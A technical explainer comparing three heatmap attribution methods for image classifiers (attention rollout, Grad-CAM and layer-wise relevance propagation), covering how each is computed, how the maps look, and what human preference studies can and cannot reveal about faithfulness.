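# Human preference among heatmap explanations of image classifiers: attention rollout, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation compared

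## What a heatmap claims, and two ways to judge it

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of skin lesion. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its weights. Attribution methods partly address this problem by scoring each part of a single image for how much it contributed to a trained classifier's output. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the image. Many papers call it a saliency map or an attribution map.

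People often have to choose between three common attribution methods. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention matrices of all the layers in a transformer. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer and weights each by the gradient of the class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. The three often give different maps for the same classifier and photograph. One way to choose is to show people the maps and ask which they prefer. How useful their answers are depends on what a heatmap is supposed to get right, and therefore on what the classifier does with an image.

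### From pixels to class scores

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. CIFAR-10, a standard teaching dataset, has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier for it turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores. Programs usually rescale the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the attribution method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph, and its top three answers were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They drew a separate map for each answer, because the regions that count towards "Labrador" need not count towards "electric guitar". A method whose map changes with the class is called class-specific.

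A convolutional network computes its class scores from feature maps. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. In an example from the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours, so it has 75 weights. At each position on the image, the network multiplies these weights by the 75 values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The results form a 28-by-28 feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Six filters produce a stack of six feature maps, to which the next layer applies its own filters. First-layer filters tend to detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes. The last layers combine the final maps into class scores. Two properties of this design matter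 for heatmaps. First, a feature map keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its top left corner comes from something near the top left of the image. Second, as the course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* put it, the whole network is a single differentiable function, so one can calculate how a small change at any point inside it would change a class score.

Li and colleagues write that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and that transformers have since taken over. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. The patches are commonly 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 of them. The network converts each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the paper's smallest model) and adds a learned code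 for the patch's position. It also adds a vector at the front called the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. All 197 vectors, or tokens, then go through a series of layers, twelve in the smallest model. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens, including itself. The weights are positive, sum to one for each receiving token, and depend on the image. They form a grid of 197 rows and 197 columns called the attention matrix. Each layer computes twelve of these matrices in parallel and adds the result of the attention step to the existing tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone. Attention can carry information between opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional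 filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

### What the map asserts

In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that people usually all call an "explanation": the decision that needs explaining, the procedure that explains it, and the picture the procedure produces. People in a preference study judge pictures, but whoever commissioned the study usually wants to choose a procedure.

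*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. The paper is about language models, but its vocabulary has spread to work on images. If a map for the class "wolf" is red over a patch of snow, the claim is that the snow contributed more to the "wolf" score than the uncoloured rest of the picture. Such a claim can be true or false. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a strict standard, under which an explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

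A heatmap is meant to show only where the influential parts of an image are. A red patch doesn't show whether colour, texture or shape mattered there. A heatmap also requires influence to be divisible among locations. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report that others make this assumption but do not endorse it themselves. The assumption fails for a classifier that responds to a carriage only when there are rails beneath it, or to a faint tint over the whole photograph, and no heatmap can fully explain the classifier's output in those cases.

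### Plausible, faithful, both or neither

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two criteria for judging an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, which for a heatmap means what the classifier computed. Many papers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, though Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, reserve it for the metrics intended to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the network must lose information, and so there will always be some input on which the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

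The best-known illustration of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained to be flawed. They taught it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. If this classifier labels a husky in snow a wolf, a heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful but looks wrong to a person, while one that highlights the husky's face looks right but misrepresents what the classifier used. A heatmap that highlights an empty corner of the sky is neither plausible nor faithful. A heatmap could be both only if the classifier relied on the animal instead of the background.

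| What the classifier relied on | What the map lights | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | The animal | Yes | Yes |
| The snow | The snow | No | Yes |
| The snow | The animal | Yes | No |
| The snow | An empty corner of sky | No | No |

A viewer of the map sees only the second column. If the map highlights the animal, the classifier and the attribution method may both have worked, or both failed. If it highlights the snow, the classifier may have learned the wrong thing and the method located it correctly, or the classifier may be sound and the method at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues describe these four cases in their review and conclude that a viewer who judges by appearance is right only when classifier and method are both sound. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that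 a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and assumes it shows how the model actually reached the prediction.

Even so, researchers have commonly judged explanations by how they look. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. One in three supported the method only with individual examples, and one in five included a user study.

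Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of their bad classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same images with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and some of the shift may come from seeing the images twice, since no comparison group did so without explanations. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also doubt that much can be learned about harder problems from a two-class problem with such an obvious bias. Still, these students saw an odd-looking explanation and correctly blamed the classifier. They were asked about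 the classifier, not whether they liked the map, and a student who learned a good deal from the snow might well have picked the husky's face as the better explanation.

Viewers can misread even a faithful map. This classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as to snow, so a viewer who concludes that it "knows wolves live in the snow" has inferred something the map does not show. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is not enough, because people read human-like intentions into an explanation, and those intentions may not match the process that produced the decision.

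### Preference, utility and localisation

Studies of heatmaps also measure three other things, and it is easy to mistake any of them for plausibility or faithfulness.

Preference is which explanation people choose, rank higher or rate higher. People may prefer a map because it is plausible, but also because it has a cleaner outline or a more legible colour scale. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues compared LIME, which marks whole patches of an image, with LRP, which traces the contours of objects. Most participants preferred LRP for its contours, so the result reflects how the maps were drawn as much as the reasons they showed.

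Utility is how much an explanation improves people's performance at a task, such as predicting the classifier's output or catching its errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP partly because people liked how its maps looked. They then asked 64 participants to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new images. Participants who had seen LRP maps with the example images were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps. The main study had no LIME group, so it cannot show whether the LRP maps people preferred were also more useful than LIME's, but it does show that maps people like may help them only slightly.

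An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. The improvement requires only some correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right.

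Localisation is the overlap between a heatmap and the object in the image, typically measured as the share of the map's high scores that fall inside a hand-drawn outline. Nielsen and colleagues count localisation scores as measures of plausibility, and many papers do the same. It is better to keep the two apart, because nobody judges the map when localisation is scored. Using the score to measure plausibility assumes that people find a map convincing when it covers the object. Localisation has a more basic flaw as a test of faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the prior knowledge used in such a comparison, here the outline, is independent of the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that uses grass to identify cats, where a method that correctly reveals this may score lower for doing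 so.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, tests separately whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier uses the lesion at all. The second test fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, records how far the classifier's score drops, and subtracts the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If nothing is left, the classifier relied on the lesion no more than on random tissue, and a map should get no credit for highlighting the lesion.

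Localisation can even improve with little change in the classifier. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) added shortcuts to pictures of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a distinctive background, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed the heatmap onto the garment. The share of attribution inside the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the garment masked out improved the heatmaps less but raised this accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The images are synthetic and the study used none of the three methods compared here, so the figures will not carry over directly. But the mechanism is general enough that training with other methods could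 also bring heatmaps closer to what people expect without changing the classifier as much.

Suppose a hundred people compare maps from attention rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP, and most of them choose LRP. They may like its fine outlines, or its maps may match the reasons they would give themselves. LRP may also be the most faithful of the three, applied to a classifier that happens to use sensible evidence. The vote is compatible with all of these explanations, and we could infer faithfulness from it only if we already knew that the classifier relies on what people rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. But explanations exist for people to use, and Dembinsky and colleagues, who are just as firm about keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart,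 still call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether explanations help anyone. Preference must be evidence of something, and the practical question is what we learn about a method when people favour its maps.

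## Computing the three heatmaps

People's preferences among heatmaps depend partly on how the heatmaps are computed. The computation determines how fine the map is, whether it can show evidence against a class as well as for it, and whether it changes when someone asks about "cat" instead of "dog". It also limits which classifiers a method can explain. Some method names cover more than one calculation. When the classifier is a transformer, "Grad-CAM" can refer to two different calculations, and LRP is a family of rules, some of which leave out negative evidence.

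### Attention rollout

Attention rollout comes from research on language. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They knew which word should matter, since the verb after "the key to the cabinets" has to agree with "key". But the attention weights were almost uniform in the upper half of the network. By that depth, each token's representation mixes information from many tokens, so a high weight at the position of "cabinets" may have little to do with the word itself. Rollout is meant to trace this mixed information back to the input.

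Rollout first averages the attention matrices of a layer's parallel units, or heads, into a single matrix W, in which row i holds the weights of token i. It also has to allow for the residual connection, the step that adds the result of attention to the existing tokens, so that each token keeps its old content alongside the new. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by adding the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and halving the sum so that every row again adds up to one:

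Â = ½W + ½I

They then multiply the matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left. For the twelve layers of the smallest vision transformer, this gives

R = Â(12) · Â(11) · … · Â(1)

The class token's row of R contains one number for each token. Removing the class token's own entry leaves 196 numbers, which are put back into a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged to the size of the image.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens: the class token and two patches, P and Q. Suppose that the patches attend only to themselves, and that the class token's attention row, in the order class token, P, Q, is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in the first layer and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) in the second. Adding the identity and halving turns these rows into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and leaves the patches' rows as they were. The class token's row of the product is then

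0.7 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.42, 0.31, 0.27)

Patch P's score of 0.31 is the sum of two paths. The class token took in 0.3 of P in the first layer and kept 0.7 of that in the second, which gives 0.21, and it took in another 0.1 directly in the second layer. Attention in the last layer alone would score Q twice as high as P, whereas rollout scores P slightly higher. The order of multiplication matters, since reversing it would give (0.42, 0.36, 0.22). The example also shows why rollout maps tend to look washed out. In each layer the class token took in clearly more of one patch than the other, but the final scores of the two patches are close together, and a real network averages over ten more layers.

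The rollout formula uses only attention matrices, so the map for a given image is the same whichever class one wants to explain, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The final layer, which turns the class token into class scores, does not affect the map. Swapping that layer's weights for "dog" and "cat" would make the classifier give the opposite answer but leave the map unchanged. Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that counted against the predicted class looks the same as one that counted for it.

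Rollout also omits most of the rest of the network. Each token contributes a separate vector, called its value, to another token's weighted average, so a large attention weight on a value close to zero changes very little. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the values and the small networks that process each token after attention among the things rollout ignores. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" and "information flow" to describe what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the tokens inside the network change.

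Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. On their grammar task, its ranking of words had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking obtained by blanking out words one at a time, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. But rollout hardly agreed with input gradients on a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews. They also proposed an alternative, attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that could reach each input token. The computation this requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

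### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks and computes each heatmap for a chosen class. It generalises the older class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each final feature map into one number and compute the class scores directly from those averages. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) replaced the weights that CAM takes from the final layer with gradients, which can be computed for any differentiable network without retraining. They chose the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to high-level content, such as parts of objects, and still keep the layout of the image.

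The calculation starts from the score y of the class in question, before the conversion to probabilities. A backward pass finds the gradient at each position of each feature map, meaning how fast y would rise with a small increase there. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions of feature map Aₖ gives that map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

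heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so each cell of the Grad-CAM heatmap covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the heatmap to full size by blending neighbouring cells. Grad-CAM's familiar smooth blobs come from this interpolation and do not show the shape of the evidence.

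Suppose a photograph shows a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom right, and the last layer has only two feature maps of four cells each. The first map peaks on the dog and the second on the cat. The gradients of the "dog" score on the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so that map's weight for "dog" is their average, 0.5. The second map's weight for "dog" is −0.25. For "cat", the first map's weight is −0.5 and the second's is 1.

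| Cell | First map | Second map | Sum for "dog" | Sum for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2, shown as 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1, shown as 0 | 4 |

Both calculations use the same feature maps but different weights, which move the bright spot from one animal to the other. Programs usually scale each heatmap to its own maximum before colouring it. This scaling makes the "dog" and "cat" heatmaps in this example look equally strong, although the original peak for "cat" is twice as high.

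Grad-CAM loses information when it averages the gradients and again when it removes negative values. Averaging gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, so if a pattern counts towards a class in one place and against it in another, the average hides the difference. Averaging loses nothing when the network ends by averaging its feature maps, because the gradient is then the same at every position. In such networks, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM up to a constant factor, and before negative values are removed, the map's cells add up to the class score, apart from that factor and any constant term. For other networks, the weights are only an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as a partial linearisation of the network after the chosen layer.

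Setting negative values to zero causes the second loss. In the example, the bottom right cell counted against "dog", but on the map it looks as if it had played no part. Selvaraju and colleagues did this to show only what raises the class score, and they report that without it the maps sometimes covered more than the object and localised it less well. The localisation argument is more about how the map should look than about what the classifier computed.

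The same paper introduces Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a fine-grained gradient map from a different method. The product can show the stripes that identify a cat as a "tiger cat", while plain Grad-CAM shows only a patch of warm colour over the animal. The two look so different that findings about how people react to one should not be applied to the other.

#### Grad-CAM on a transformer

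A vision transformer has no late convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use. The 196 patch tokens from the last layer, arranged as a 14 by 14 feature map, can't replace it, because the network computes the class scores from the class token alone. The gradient for each of those patch tokens is therefore exactly zero.

Chefer and colleagues found that using the last attention layer instead worked best. They take the class token's row from each head's attention matrix, drop the class token's own entry, and reshape the rest into a 14 by 14 grid. Each head's grid then serves as one feature map in the usual Grad-CAM calculation. The standard model has only twelve of these maps, compared with 512 in VGG, and each is a pattern of attention. The resulting heatmap shows where the class token drew information from in the last layer, with more weight on the heads that mattered for the class.

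In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) reshape the final block's patch tokens into a grid, with one feature map for each number in a token's vector. Given the zero gradients, this can work only if the program takes the tokens before the last attention step, or if the network averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. Researchers call both versions Grad-CAM.

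On a transformer, a Grad-CAM map loses the link it had on a convolutional network between position in the feature map and position in the image. By a late layer, each patch token has taken in information from the whole image. A bright cell therefore marks a token that mattered to the class score, but the information in that token may have come from elsewhere in the image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

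LRP treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the shares, which they call relevance, add up to the score in every layer from the output back to the pixels:

f(x) = Σ R (last layer) = … = Σ R (first layer) = Σ R (pixels)

This is the conservation principle. If the score for "dog" is 12, the relevances of all the pixels should sum to 12. A pixel with a relevance of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the score, and a pixel with negative relevance counts against the class. Rollout and Grad-CAM scores generally can't be read this way, except for Grad-CAM in the special case above.

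Conservation alone does not determine the map. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that satisfies conservation but is useless, because it distributes relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. Every input then gets the same sign as the prediction, even if it counted against that prediction. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and leave the choice of rule open, so two programs can both compute LRP correctly and produce different maps.

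Their basic rule follows the network's own sums. Most layers compute each output j by multiplying every input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ and adding up the products. Write zᵢⱼ for the product xᵢwᵢⱼ and zⱼ for the total. Input i then gets a share of each output's relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose three inputs contribute 2, −1 and 2 to an output of 3, and this output has a relevance of 3. The basic rule then assigns the inputs relevances of 2, −1 and 2, equal to their contributions. A constant term in the layer also absorbs a share of the relevance, and that share does not reach the pixels. Activation functions, which transform each number separately (for example by setting negative values to zero), pass relevance on unchanged.

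The basic rule produces very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 2 and −1.9, the output is 0.1, and a relevance of 3 becomes 60 for one input and −57 for the other. The sum is still 3, but the map would show two intense spots of opposite colour. The epsilon rule reduces this effect by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. With ε = 1, the two inputs get about 5.5 and −5.2, and ε absorbs the rest of the relevance.

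The alpha-beta rule loses nothing to a stabiliser, because it shares out positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Here the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive parts count. The more recent gamma rule is a compromise that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before sharing. At γ = 0 it is the epsilon rule, and for very large γ it approaches the version with positive parts only. The same three contributions come out quite differently under these rules:

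| Rule | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1 | Input contributing 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by absolute size (the useless rule) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Basic | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.875 | −0.75 | 1.875 | 3 |

A heatmap would show the middle input as pale blue, deep blue or blank, depending on a setting that many papers mention only in an appendix. Practitioners also mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies the epsilon rule to the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below it. The resulting maps of tissue samples have one score per pixel, scaled to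 between −1 and 1, with red for evidence for a class and blue for evidence against it.

A signed map at pixel level can show that the absence of a feature counts as evidence, which a blob cannot. Bach and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "1", where the evidence is partly the vertical stroke and partly the absence of a horizontal stroke at its top, which would make the digit a "7". An LRP map can put relevance on that empty space if the program has rescaled the pixels so that the background isn't zero. Under the basic rule, a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance because it contributes nothing to any sum.

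LRP starts from the score of one chosen class, so in principle it is class-specific, but in practice its maps for different classes can be hard to tell apart. When Chefer and colleagues explained two classes in images that contained an object of each, LRP produced nearly the same map for both. Of the existing methods they tested, only Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps. They suggest that methods that trace the score all the way back to the pixels highlight whatever is visually prominent, which blurs the difference between classes. However, their LRP baseline counted only positive contributions, discarding the evidence against a class, so the finding may not hold for every version of LRP. Other researchers have dealt with the problem by subtracting the maps of competing classes.

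### Sharing out relevance through attention

The rules above suit layers that add up inputs with fixed weights, but attention weights also come from the image. For every token, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and the value vector mentioned earlier. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a matching score. The softmax function turns each row of scores into attention weights, which then multiply the values. The output is therefore a product of weights and values that both depend on the image, so a rule has to specify how to divide the credit between them.

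Chefer and colleagues prove that applying LRP's rule directly to a product gives each factor the product's full relevance. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 make an output of 2 with a relevance of 2, the weight and the value each get 2, which doubles the total. Residual connections conserve relevance, but they can split it into huge numbers. If a layer adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Their method rescales the shares at both multiplications and residual connections to keep the totals constant and the parts bounded.

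It then departs from LRP. Instead of carrying relevance on to the pixels, they stop at each layer's attention matrix A and multiply its relevance R, entry by entry, by the gradient ∇A of the class score. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity:

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ R)

Multiplying these matrices across the layers and reading the class token's row gives the heatmap. This step is the same as in rollout, except that these matrices replace the plain attention weights, and the gradient makes the map class-specific. If more attention to a patch would lower the "dog" score, the patch is left out of the "dog" map, however much attention it received. The map has one score per patch and no negative values, and its scores do not add up to the class score. Because the method uses LRP inside a variant of rollout, a study that reports results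 for "LRP on a vision transformer" may have used this hybrid. The hybrid's maps look very different from the red and blue maps of classic LRP.

The LRP part may not be needed. A follow-up by the same group, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), leaves it out and reports maps that focus more on the relevant parts of the image.

#### Constant attention weights

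*XAI for Transformers* (2022) keeps to LRP proper and removes the difficulty by treating the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. The attention step then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of values, to which the basic rule applies. The method also holds constant the scaling factor in layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard spread. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

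The drawback of CP-LRP is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Suppose a collar in one patch leads the network to attend to the dog's face in another. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the face, whose value entered the average, but not to the collar, which helped set the weight. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also lacked LRP rules for the small networks between the attention blocks, applying them only inside the blocks.

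#### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) presents rules that also send relevance through the attention weights. When the network multiplies weights by values, or queries by keys, each factor gets half the relevance. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, each would get 1, and the total stays at 2. Layer normalisation passes relevance on unchanged.

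Softmax needs a rule of its own. If xᵢ is a matching score, sᵢ the attention weight it turns into, and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the relevance of the score is

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For example, softmax turns matching scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger weight has a relevance of 1 and the smaller one has none, the rule passes 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first score and nothing to the second. The other 0.76 is lost from the map. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax produces equal, positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of its output is not due to the input.

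For vision transformers, AttnLRP also replaces the epsilon rule in ordinary layers with the gamma rule, because the epsilon rule gave noisy maps. In the paper's own perturbation test on a vision transformer, this change more than doubled the score of CP-LRP, while AttnLRP's attention rules added only about 2% more. Someone who downloads "AttnLRP" and leaves γ at an unsuitable value may therefore get a worse map than the method can produce, and the paper lists the tuning of γ as an open problem.

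You and colleagues found a more basic difficulty with splitting relevance equally between factors, which is that the result depends on how the multiplications are grouped. Take y = 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives the numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, and setting any one of the numbers to zero would reduce the output by the full 24. They confirmed the effect in a small network for handwritten digits that had no softmax. Ordinary attention has softmax between its two multiplications, which rules out this particular regrouping, and they say only that the problem may persist there.

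They also question the softmax rule because it relies on the effect of very small changes. When several matching scores are large and similar, it can miss the effect of removing one of them completely. In tests on the language model BERT, CP-LRP matched the effect of removing words one at a time better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on tests that remove many parts in sequence. It is therefore still unclear whether relevance should pass through the attention weights.

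### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, noticed that earlier versions of LRP dropped the relevance belonging to the patches' position codes, which breaks conservation at the last step. Their version, PA-LRP, divides the relevance between the patch and its position in proportion to the size of their contributions. For example, if one entry of a token is the sum of 3 from the patch and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 4, the patch gets 3 and the position gets 1. For transformers that encode position inside each attention layer, they collect a separate share at every layer. They then add up the positive parts of all these shares, so the final map has no negative values.

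The resulting maps look less fragmented than AttnLRP's and cover more of the object, which is likely to make them more convincing. However, the extra colour needs careful interpretation. The standard vision transformer uses the same position embedding for a given location in every photograph, so a patch can light up partly because of where it is rather than what it shows.

Many newer transformers pose another problem. Swin, for instance, computes attention only within small windows and merges neighbouring tokens as it goes, so that the grid shrinks from stage to stage. AttnLRP has no rules for such steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that one rule per new design is unnecessary, because nearly all of these networks arrange the same four kinds of operation in different ways:

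| Operation | Examples | Rule in HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | Most layers, merging of patches | Gamma rule |
| Product of two quantities that depend on the image | Attention weights times values | All relevance to one factor, as in CP-LRP |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, layer normalisation | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Cutting into windows, shifting, joining | Relevance moves along with the numbers |

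Merging four neighbouring patches, for example, joins their vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix of weights. This is a rearrangement followed by a weighted sum, so it needs no new rule. A chain of operations conserves relevance if each operation does. State-space models, which mix tokens by a different mechanism, would need a fifth rule, and the existing rules also don't fully cover the hybrid network MobileViT. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) goes further by attaching rules to the individual operations that the software records while the network runs, so the type of layer no longer matters.

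The *HiLRP* paper also documents a failure that isn't visible in the map. Programs usually compute modern versions of LRP by altering the gradient calculation and multiplying each input by its altered gradient. If a program leaves the gradient calculation of one normalisation layer unaltered, the relevance before that layer adds up to exactly zero, because doubling all the layer's inputs leaves its output unchanged, so the positive and negative products must cancel. In five newer transformers, straightforward extensions of AttnLRP either collapsed to zero in this way or inflated the relevance severalfold. The maps still had a brightest point, often on the object, and still passed localisation tests. LRP users can check for the failure by adding up the whole map and comparing the total with the class score.

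By that measure, AttnLRP's softmax rule does poorly even where it runs as intended. It retained 0.29 of the relevance in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, against 0.82 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP's rule localised objects better on a standard vision transformer. They still chose CP-LRP, which conserves more relevance, and accepted that the maps would match the objects less well.

### How the maps look and where they apply

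Most of the differences in appearance follow from these calculations. Rollout gives one score per patch and averages repeatedly, so its maps are diffuse, with isolated bright patches in the background. Achtibat and colleagues also describe a checkerboard pattern, which comes from the coarse grid. Grad-CAM enlarges an equally coarse grid but usually concentrates on one region, so its maps show a smooth blob. LRP scores individual pixels, and its first-layer shares depend on filters that respond mostly to edges, which is probably why its maps trace outlines and textures. A rater who has seen a few of each could tell them apart without knowing anything about the classifier, and a fair preference study has to account for this.

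The choice of classifier can decide a comparison because some methods don't work properly on some networks. Rollout needs a class token and attention between all the tokens, and it was undefined on six of the seven transformers in the *Does Explainability Transfer?* benchmark. Grad-CAM needs a feature map near the output that keeps the layout of the image. The *HiLRP* paper shows a nearly uniform Grad-CAM map for EfficientViT, whose attention uses less compute but leaves no such feature map. All three methods can rarely run unmodified on the same network, so most comparisons adapt at least one. The table gives resolutions for images of 224 by 224 pixels and, for transformers, patches of 16 by 16.

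| Method | Class-specific? | Resolution | Signed? | Architectures | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | 14 × 14 patches | No | Standard vision transformers | Diffuse, with scattered bright patches |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 14 × 14 cells in VGG, then smoothed | No | Convolutional networks; most transformers after adaptation | Smooth blob |
| Classic LRP | Yes in the formula, often weakly in practice | Single pixels | Yes, unless only positive parts count | Convolutional networks | Fine-grained, with outlines |
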